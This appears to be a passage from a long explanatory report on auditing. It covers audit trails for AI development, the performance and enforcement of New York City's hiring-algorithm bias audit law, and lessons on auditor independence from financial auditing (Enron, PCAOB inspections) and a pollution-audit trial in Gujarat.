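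People may also behave differently when someone is writing down what they say. Developers might think harder about their choices, which supporters of auditing would count as a success, but they might equally have their awkward conversations somewhere else. Wu did not try to measure either effect. His script changed the system directly by building in his own idea of a panel discussion. He is open about this, but an auditor could not treat his notes on the script as independent evidence. He was also a paid intern at the foundation at the time, although he states that the research was academically independent and formed part of his thesis.

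Confidentiality limits what anyone else can check. Wu could not publish the code and other technical material he had seen, because most of it belonged to unfinished research, and a commercial lab would probably be stricter. An ethnographic trail also records what individual employees said. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, warn that companies should not use the existence of logs to justify surveilling workers, and the warning applies more strongly to notes on conversations.

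One observer spent three months in one small non-profit lab, which had less reason than most companies to keep him out. His study shows that ordinary technical work contains value judgements an outsider can spot, but it provides little evidence about a company that is about to launch a profitable product. Wu's audit trail also doesn't cover the people affected by the results. *Through the Praxis Lens*, a later conference abstract that cites him, proposes that ethnographers also work in communities that AI developers rarely reach.

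An auditor still needs a baseline. Wu's notes explain how the lab came to value novelty, but he deliberately began without a set of principles, so nobody can tell from the notes alone whether the lab was right to value it. He accepts this and offers the trail as a complement to existing audits. An auditor who reads the notes first may also pick principles that the lab happened to satisfy. The organisation should therefore publish its baseline before the audit and save any principle drawn from the notes for the next audit.

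### Records that software keeps

Much of the work on audit trails from 2025 and 2026 relies on software instead of observers. Developers already use programs to track their experiments. According to *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), the standard ones record data versions, model versions and training settings, but they are not built to record how a team prepared the data or chose features. They are therefore not built to record a decision like the bank's about foreign credit history.

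Ojewale and colleagues want to add the human decisions. In their design, software logs training runs, tests and launches, while people enter approvals and exceptions under their own names, with reasons. Each entry includes a code calculated from the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. An auditor could establish which version of a model was in use on a given day and who had approved it. But the chain only shows whether an entry has been altered, so the bank's April entry would pass every check. The researchers acknowledge that their trail records the order of events but not their causes, and they leave to future work whether keeping one changes anyone's behaviour.

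Better evidence for Wu's point about lost alternatives comes from a study of ordinary software. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, read the comments, discussions and reviews connected with 63 changes to five Java projects. The developers stated the goal of 61 changes and the need for 34, but mentioned alternatives for only nine. The researchers had no access to chats or meetings, where the developers may have said more.

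AI developers leave similar gaps. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) examined changes to the built-in instructions of four open-source coding agents, which write and edit software. They grouped the changes into 496 units. Developers gave some reason for 90% of these, but explained why they had changed the instructions, rather than the surrounding code, for only 48%. They cited safety or security for just 13 units. Developers gave no reason for 38% of the units that had not gone through a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review, compared with 7% of those that had. Bigger changes may be more likely both to be reviewed and to need explaining. Even so, asking a colleague to review each change looks like an easy way to get reasons written down at the time.

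Some AI agents now run experiments. Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, had agents propose changes to machine-learning programs while separate software decided whether to keep each change and recorded the result. Over 1,445 trials, the software logged every rejected and failed attempt and the agent's stated reason for it. Wong compared this with a log of valid results alone. That log omitted 43 of 50 trials, but Wong had designed it to omit failures and had picked one case in which every trial failed.

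This is a fuller list of dead ends than any ethnographer could compile. But the software kept a change only if it improved a preset score, and the log does not show why someone chose that score. A similar log at the bank would not explain the choice of statistical parity. The log was also less permanent than its design suggests. When Wong found that some runs had started from the wrong files, scripts outside the logging system deleted the records of those runs before the rerun. He disclosed this and notes that nobody has tested whether such logs help human auditors.

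Developers discuss options with coding agents in writing, so software can save the discussions. The company Entire offers a tool that stores the prompts, transcript and actions behind each code change. *Tracybot* (2026) describes a similar tool that can turn important conversations into separate decision records. Both tools do part of an ethnographer's job at very little cost.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to keep. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for discarding long transcripts, which may be full of dead ends, and keeping written decisions and reasons instead. Wu sees the dead ends as a large part of the reason to keep a record. Summaries are also risky if an AI system writes them. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that AI-written summaries of session logs "abbreviated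 or obscured" how the agent had made its decisions.

Even a complete transcript contains only what passed between the developer and the agent. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) points out that researchers will still make some decisions by hand, outside the saved history. If the Belgrade lab had used such a tool, the transcript might have preserved the instruction to extract key points and supporting facts, and perhaps the manager's worry about the border wall. It would have preserved the debater's advice only if somebody had mentioned it to the agent.

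## Hiring software: from voluntary audits to New York City's law

Wu's audit trail would contain detailed notes that few people outside the lab could read. Audits of hiring software usually cover much less, often a single statistic, but some are public. HireVue and Pymetrics, which sold such software, commissioned audits voluntarily. New York City then required a narrow kind of audit.

### Two audits that companies commissioned

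HireVue sells video interviews and automated assessments of job applicants. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its software. ORCAA examined one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, and relied heavily on interviews with people who had a stake in it. HireVue announced the results in January 2021, saying that the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. It released the report through its own website.

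Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution who read the report, objected that it did not support a conclusion about all of HireVue's assessments. ORCAA had not examined the analysis of applicants' faces, which had drawn much of the criticism of HireVue and which the company was abandoning. *Outsider Oversight* cites the conflicting accounts of this audit as evidence that a company can manipulate a consultant's work if it controls publication. The paper also lists HireVue among companies that critics accused of focusing on fairness and diverting attention from harder questions, such as whether the product is valid, meaning that it measures what the job requires. Software that scored applicants at random would treat all groups alike on average, but it would not help an employer identify who could do the job.

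Pymetrics sold short computer games that employers used to screen applicants. The company promised to adjust each model until it met the four-fifths rule, under which no group's pass rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. It paid a team at Northeastern University about $100,000 to check this promise. The researchers examined the source code, tried to get unfair models past the company's safeguards, and concluded that the software did what Pymetrics claimed. They published the work in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), a paper with four Pymetrics employees among its eight authors.

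Pymetrics paid for the audit and helped to write it up. To address doubts about their independence, the researchers disclosed the funding and the terms, which allowed them to publish what they found. But they only checked whether the company kept a promise it had chosen to make, and did not examine whether its games identified good employees.

The charge of audit-washing fits HireVue better than Pymetrics. HireVue announced a finding about one use of its product in a way that suggested it applied to the whole product. The Northeastern team that audited Pymetrics tested the code and explained its methods in a paper that other researchers could criticise. Both companies, though, could choose whether to be audited.

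### What New York City requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit and they give the required notices. The audit must be less than a year old.

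The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The department's rules define that phrase narrowly. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

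Suppose two employers rent the same résumé-scoring program. The first gives the score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and references 25%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 40% and the score 35%, so it doesn't. Someone who applied to both would have no way to know how each employer weights the score, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit.

The law requires an independent auditor, described in *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) as an expert with no financial stake in the company or the audit's outcome. But the employer hires the auditor. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies often select and pay their auditors, an arrangement that has distorted auditors' reports in other industries. The rules specify what an auditor must calculate, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points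 out that they leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Auditors' access to hiring tools is a particular problem because the law places duties on employers, while vendors usually build and maintain the tools. The city can regulate employers within its borders, but many vendors are based elsewhere. An auditor hired by an employer may therefore never see the vendor's code or training data.

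Employers must post a summary of the results conspicuously in the employment section of their websites. They must also tell applicants that they use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. DLA Piper says applicants have a right to opt out by requesting another selection process. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, such as for an applicant with a disability, so applicants who object to the software may only be able to avoid it by not applying.

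Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant, so employers cannot easily work out how much they could be fined.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software advances 80 of the men (40%) and 60 of the women (30%). The women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, and the men's is 1. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

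A ratio of 0.75 breaks the four-fifths rule. US agencies generally treat such a result as evidence of "adverse impact", also called disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral selection method puts one group at a disadvantage. The rule is a rule of thumb, and breaking it does not prove illegal discrimination but can lead to an investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, has complied and may keep using the software. Other discrimination laws still apply, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to explain or reduce the gap.

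Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, and divides those rates in the same way. Employers rarely choose the top half of applicants, so this figure can be badly misleading. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the employer would publish a ratio for women of 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. But if it interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men and six are women, the women's ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

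Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is statistically reasonable because a ratio based on a handful of people can swing widely by chance. But the groups left out are often Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, so applicants from these groups may learn nothing from an audit about how the software treats them.

Even a correctly calculated ratio leaves many ethical questions open. Like statistical parity at the invented bank, the ratio compares outcomes regardless of who was qualified. The law also does not require a test of whether the software is valid. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) treats validity as the central question for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency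 that enforces laws against discrimination at work.

The required statistics do not cover age, disability or pregnancy, all of which have long been grounds for discrimination in hiring. They also do not cover privacy or whether a rejected applicant can get an explanation. Employers do not have to publish the same figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 cannot know whether a person would have been fairer.

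### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what a job seeker would find a few months after enforcement began. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, then added leading providers of internships and the companies whose audits they had already seen. After removing businesses that had no US presence or were far from New York, they drew a random sample of 391.

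The researchers recruited 155 Cornell students and trained each for an hour. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes. They saved anything that looked like an audit or a notice, and the researchers discarded the false positives. The researchers also wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. Twenty-six employers replied, and two supplied audits.

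| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Some of the 18 had posted the same report as other customers of their software vendor, so there were 13 different reports.

The students found no audit posted by 373 employers, but the researchers do not conclude that these employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its software was not covered. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. It might have sent the notice to applicants by email or post, which the law allows and which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. The documents might also have been online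 where nobody could find them. Only some of these explanations would involve a breach, and an outsider cannot tell which applies.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The term describes what the public can know and does not accuse the employer of wrongdoing. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them.

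The replies suggest that employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York, which is the kind of change supporters of auditing hope for. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its software.

The sample leans towards companies that hire graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also searched in the first five months of enforcement, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. But an ordinary applicant would probably do worse than the students, who had training, knew exactly what they were looking for, and still often gave up after clicking through nearly 20 pages.

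### What employers published

The 13 reports contained 386 impact ratios, and nearly all were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that many employers with worse results kept them private, though the employers may also have been using fair software. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It did not reply to the researchers, and may simply have stopped using the software.

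An employer with a low ratio has a reason to hide it, because publishing it would give federal investigators and rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Not publishing risks a city fine, which for a single daily violation would come to at most $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more. Publishing is therefore riskiest for the employers whose software most needs attention.

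Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against disparate impact. If federal agencies bring fewer disparate impact cases, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low ratio, though rejected applicants can still sue. Employers may also have less reason to measure the gap.

A later and larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more low ratios. The researchers collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, because some reports covered several tools or jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

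The two results are less contradictory than they look because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. A typical report in the first study had about 30 ratios, so a few low ones could be spread over many reports. The second study shows that many employers publish unflattering figures, so fear of lawsuits cannot have stopped every employer with such figures from publishing, but the study provides no information about audits that stayed private.

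Gerchick and colleagues also found reasons to distrust the favourable figures. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rate for each group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have unknown backgrounds, then:

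*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

If the software selects 72 of 200 women (36%) and 80 of 200 men (40%), the women's ratio is 0.9. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 24% (72 of 300) and the ratio 0.6. If the software had selected all 100 of those women, the ratio would be 1.43.

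By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants will hardly ever all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. An employer could narrow the range by persuading more applicants to state their race and sex, but applicants may reasonably worry about how the employer would use the answers.

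Some audits contained no information about real applicants. If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use data from other employers or "test data" from another source. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data, and in some of these the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores produce similar averages for every group, whatever the software does, so the resulting ratios are worthless as evidence about the software.

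Pooling data from several employers also makes audits harder to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington have posted reports on HireVue's tools that seem to include results from the same underlying analyses. The law permits pooling, so this is not necessarily a breach. But each employer may set its own cut-off score, and a reader of JetBlue's report cannot tell how much of it describes applicants to JetBlue.

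Companies nevertheless made broad claims. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm that reported a failure. This is audit-washing under a compulsory scheme, and it is easier because there is no official passing mark, so companies and auditors can invent their own.

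### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper says the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, but people had trouble making them. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that 311 told one test caller to send the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and conducted about a fifth of the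 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DCI also conducted all the audits in which they found duplicated results.)

Even a working telephone line would have been of limited help, because applicants who don't know that software scored their résumés wouldn't know to complain about it.

The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies, drawn from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and public posting. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

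The department missed problems even where somebody else had already found them and the documents were public. The figure of 17 can't be used to estimate how many of the city's other employers broke the law, because these 32 companies had all published audits and were presumably among the more law-abiding.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, advice from the technology office, and investigations that could include interviews and demonstrations of the software.

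The department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some of them. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows this. The review of 32 companies taken from researchers' lists suggests that the Comptroller was right.

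Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

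All this makes stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely. But WilmerHale's list of priorities also includes pricing, subscriptions and customer service, so the new staff will have to divide their time between these and hiring audits. WilmerHale also defends companies in investigations, which gives it some interest in stressing the danger. In its 2025 response, the department still planned to wait for complaints.

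### Which part failed

The measure, the employer's discretion and the city's enforcement all contributed. One way to compare them is to imagine fixing each one alone.

An audit with a better measure might cover age and disability, test the cut-off scores that employers use, and report the uncertainty from missing data. The few employers that publish audits would then publish better ones, but people applying to other employers would still have no audit to read.

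Better enforcement would catch faulty audits like those the Comptroller's staff found, but it would be slower against an employer that had published nothing. An inspector would first have to find out whether the employer used scoring software, and then how much weight its managers gave to the score. The managers may not know themselves, since a recruiter who glances at the score before reading a résumé could honestly say that the résumé counted for more, even if it hadn't.

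A wider definition would remove much of that difficulty. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An applicant or journalist who learned that an employer used such a system could then check for an audit, and if there were none, the employer would clearly be in breach. But the change would also weaken the incentive employers now have to rely less on software, because a company would have to pay for an audit even if its recruiters mostly ignored the scores.

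The employer's discretion therefore seems to have done the most damage. It makes enforcement harder, and it prevents anyone from calculating how many employers comply, because nobody knows how many of the 373 employers without a posted audit should have had one. This judgement is therefore based on how the law works rather than on a count. The enforcement failures were easier to avoid, since the department could have used its own workbook without any change in the law.

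The lack of a minimum ratio matters mainly because employers must also publish their results. A minimum would make it illegal to use the worst tools, but it might tempt employers to adjust their data until they reached it. Wright and colleagues also discuss a safe harbour, which would protect employers that disclose their results from some legal liability. Employers could then be honest at less risk, but people the software had treated unfairly might find it harder to win compensation.

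### The case for a narrow test

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing firm Eticas describe building software to run the tests the law requires. They report problems with the law's metrics, its coverage of different groups and the reliability of the data. They could automate the tests only because the law specifies what to calculate. No one could write a similar program to check whether AstraZeneca had kept its promise to treat people "fairly and equitably".

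A narrow test also lets outsiders check the auditor's work. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law requires. Some auditors had apparently left small groups out when choosing the highest rate. The researchers found these problems without access to the software, but nobody outside AstraZeneca can check its auditors' work in this way.

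Although Wright and colleagues criticize the law, they think it has begun to do some good by making employers pause, measure their results and discuss whether they need the software. The company that stopped using it in New York is an example. Fewer automated decisions would mean less algorithmic bias, but the researchers point out that overall discrimination could rise or fall, depending on how fair the human recruiters are.

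The defence works best if the figures stay public long enough for someone to check them. New York has no central collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced the 2023 report with the 2024 one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues dropped one report from their study because it disappeared from its website before they could verify the data. They recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator and keep the old ones online.

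## Financial auditing and who pays the auditor

New York's hiring law requires an independent auditor but lets the employer choose and pay one. US public companies have long had the same arrangement with the accountants who audit their annual accounts. Finance, unlike AI, has decades of evidence on how this arrangement affects auditors and how far a regulator can offset those effects.

### How a financial auditor reaches an opinion

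The invented bank needs a financial audit too. Suppose its managers report 50,000 loans worth $500 million and an annual pre-tax profit of $40 million. An accounting firm has to give an opinion on whether investors can rely on those figures.

The auditor checks the accounts against accounting standards, which specify how a company should record each kind of transaction. The standards leave room for judgement, for instance in estimating how many borrowers will default, but every listed bank in the country uses the same ones.

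The auditor then decides how large an error must be to count as material, meaning that it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit, which here is $2 million. The auditor can ignore trivial mistakes and concentrate on items that could be wrong by that much.

The auditor also examines internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors. If the bank requires a second employee to approve every loan, the auditor checks whether this happens. Good controls allow the auditor to check fewer loans individually.

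Nobody could check all 50,000 loan records, so the auditor takes a sample. If 3% of the records are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad record, but a sample of 25 has a 53% chance. The auditor uses the errors in the sample to estimate the error in the whole loan book, then compares that estimate with the $2 million.

Some evidence has to come from outside the bank, because a dishonest manager can forge internal records. The auditor writes to a sample of borrowers to ask what they owe, and to other banks to confirm how much money the bank keeps with them. The borrowers and other banks reply directly to the auditor, so managers cannot alter the answers.

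If the evidence supports the accounts, the auditor gives the opinion that they are fair in all material respects. This opinion provides reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. If managers refuse to correct a material error, the auditor has to disclose that in the opinion.

An ethics-based audit has some of these elements and lacks others:

| Element | Financial audit | Ethics-based audit |
|---|---|---|
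| Shared rules | Accounting standards | Usually only the company's own principles |
| Materiality | A threshold based on what matters to investors | No agreed threshold; the bank chose its own limit of five points |
| Internal controls | Auditors test them | Process auditors do much the same |
| Sampling | The auditor chooses the items | Possible, but at AstraZeneca the business chose the projects |
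| Outside evidence | Letters from banks and customers | Rare; auditors talk mostly to the client's staff |

Outside evidence would be the easiest to add. The bank's ethics auditor could write to a sample of refused applicants and ask what reason the bank had given them. Shared rules and thresholds would be much harder, because people disagree about what is fair. A financial auditor can also measure every error in dollars and add the errors together. Two $1.2 million overstatements are each below the bank's threshold, but their total exceeds it. An ethics auditor has no common unit for adding a privacy breach to a gap in approval rates.

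Financial auditors also depend on records made at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight of AI begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. In the best-known failure in financial auditing, the auditor lacked independence.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and also sold Enron consulting and other services. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An Andersen partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put both sums at risk.

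According to *Outsider Oversight*, many people think that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client, contributed to accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Andersen employees had destroyed documents about the audit, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had long since stopped auditing public companies.

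Andersen had accounting standards, materiality thresholds and sampling methods, so better technique would not have been enough to prevent the failure. The case is weaker evidence that consulting work in particular compromises auditors, since a firm might also bend its judgement to keep a $25 million audit.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricts the other services an audit firm may sell to a company it audits and requires the partner in charge of an audit to rotate. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. A fee on public companies and broker-dealers funds the PCAOB, as CFO Dive explains, so its inspectors do not depend on payments negotiated with the audit firms they inspect.

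Financial auditors still have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, urged Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues recount this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) and add that they knew of no reform in any field that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

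### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. For each audit they select, inspectors read part of the auditor's file. They record a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A deficiency, if the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest rates, which the PCAOB published in August 2026:

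| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Big Four's rate had been lower before, at 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors faulted an even larger share of brokerage audits, 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

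A deficiency does not mean the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits out of 64. In one, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices a consumer goods company used to record revenue in some of its business units. Its sample for testing revenue in one unit was also too small. The inspectors did not identify an incorrect opinion in any of the three audits, but they often cannot tell whether an opinion is incorrect, because they see only the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures.

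The rates also don't describe a typical audit. Inspectors picked 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they looked risky and only 12 at random. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

Even so, two decades after Enron, the world's largest accounting firms signed opinions without enough evidence in about a quarter of the audits inspectors examined in 2022 and 2023. The firms had detailed standards to follow and knew inspectors would come every year. AI auditors mostly have neither detailed standards nor annual inspections, so there is little reason to expect their work to be better.

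Inspection seems to improve audits. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work than those, mostly abroad, whom the PCAOB was not allowed to inspect. Another study found that inspections improved quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

### Doubts about the latest figures

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, questions the fall from 20% to 8% in a single year in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculates that the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds that EY's improvement was due to chance at about 1 in 6,000.

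That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause. Inspectors may have picked easier audits, and the PCAOB warns that its results may not be comparable from year to year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board, or the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. Each firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to challenge it privately. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's four all had the same date.

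Kramer admits he is speculating. Federal law keeps the drafts confidential, so outsiders cannot settle the question. He suggests that companies ask their own auditors what changed between the draft and the final report.

The PCAOB's insecure position makes his suspicion harder to dismiss. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4% to $362 million in 2026, and Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports a further cut for 2027.

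The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In November, however, it created five new units in its enforcement division, according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026).

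A central fee has protected the PCAOB from the firms it inspects but not from the politicians who control its budget and appointments. A regulator for AI auditors would have the same weakness.

### The trial in Gujarat

Inspecting auditors doesn't change their main incentive, because the client still hires and pays them. Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when that arrangement changes. The more polluting plants there have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996.

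The plants hired the auditors, but no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

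The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
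- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants that still hired their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke at these plants were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors had also reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' checks. Readings in that range make a plant appear compliant without being low enough to raise suspicion.

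Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29 in 100 readings as within the limit. Under the new system, the figure fell by about 80%, to roughly five in 100. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting honest auditors.

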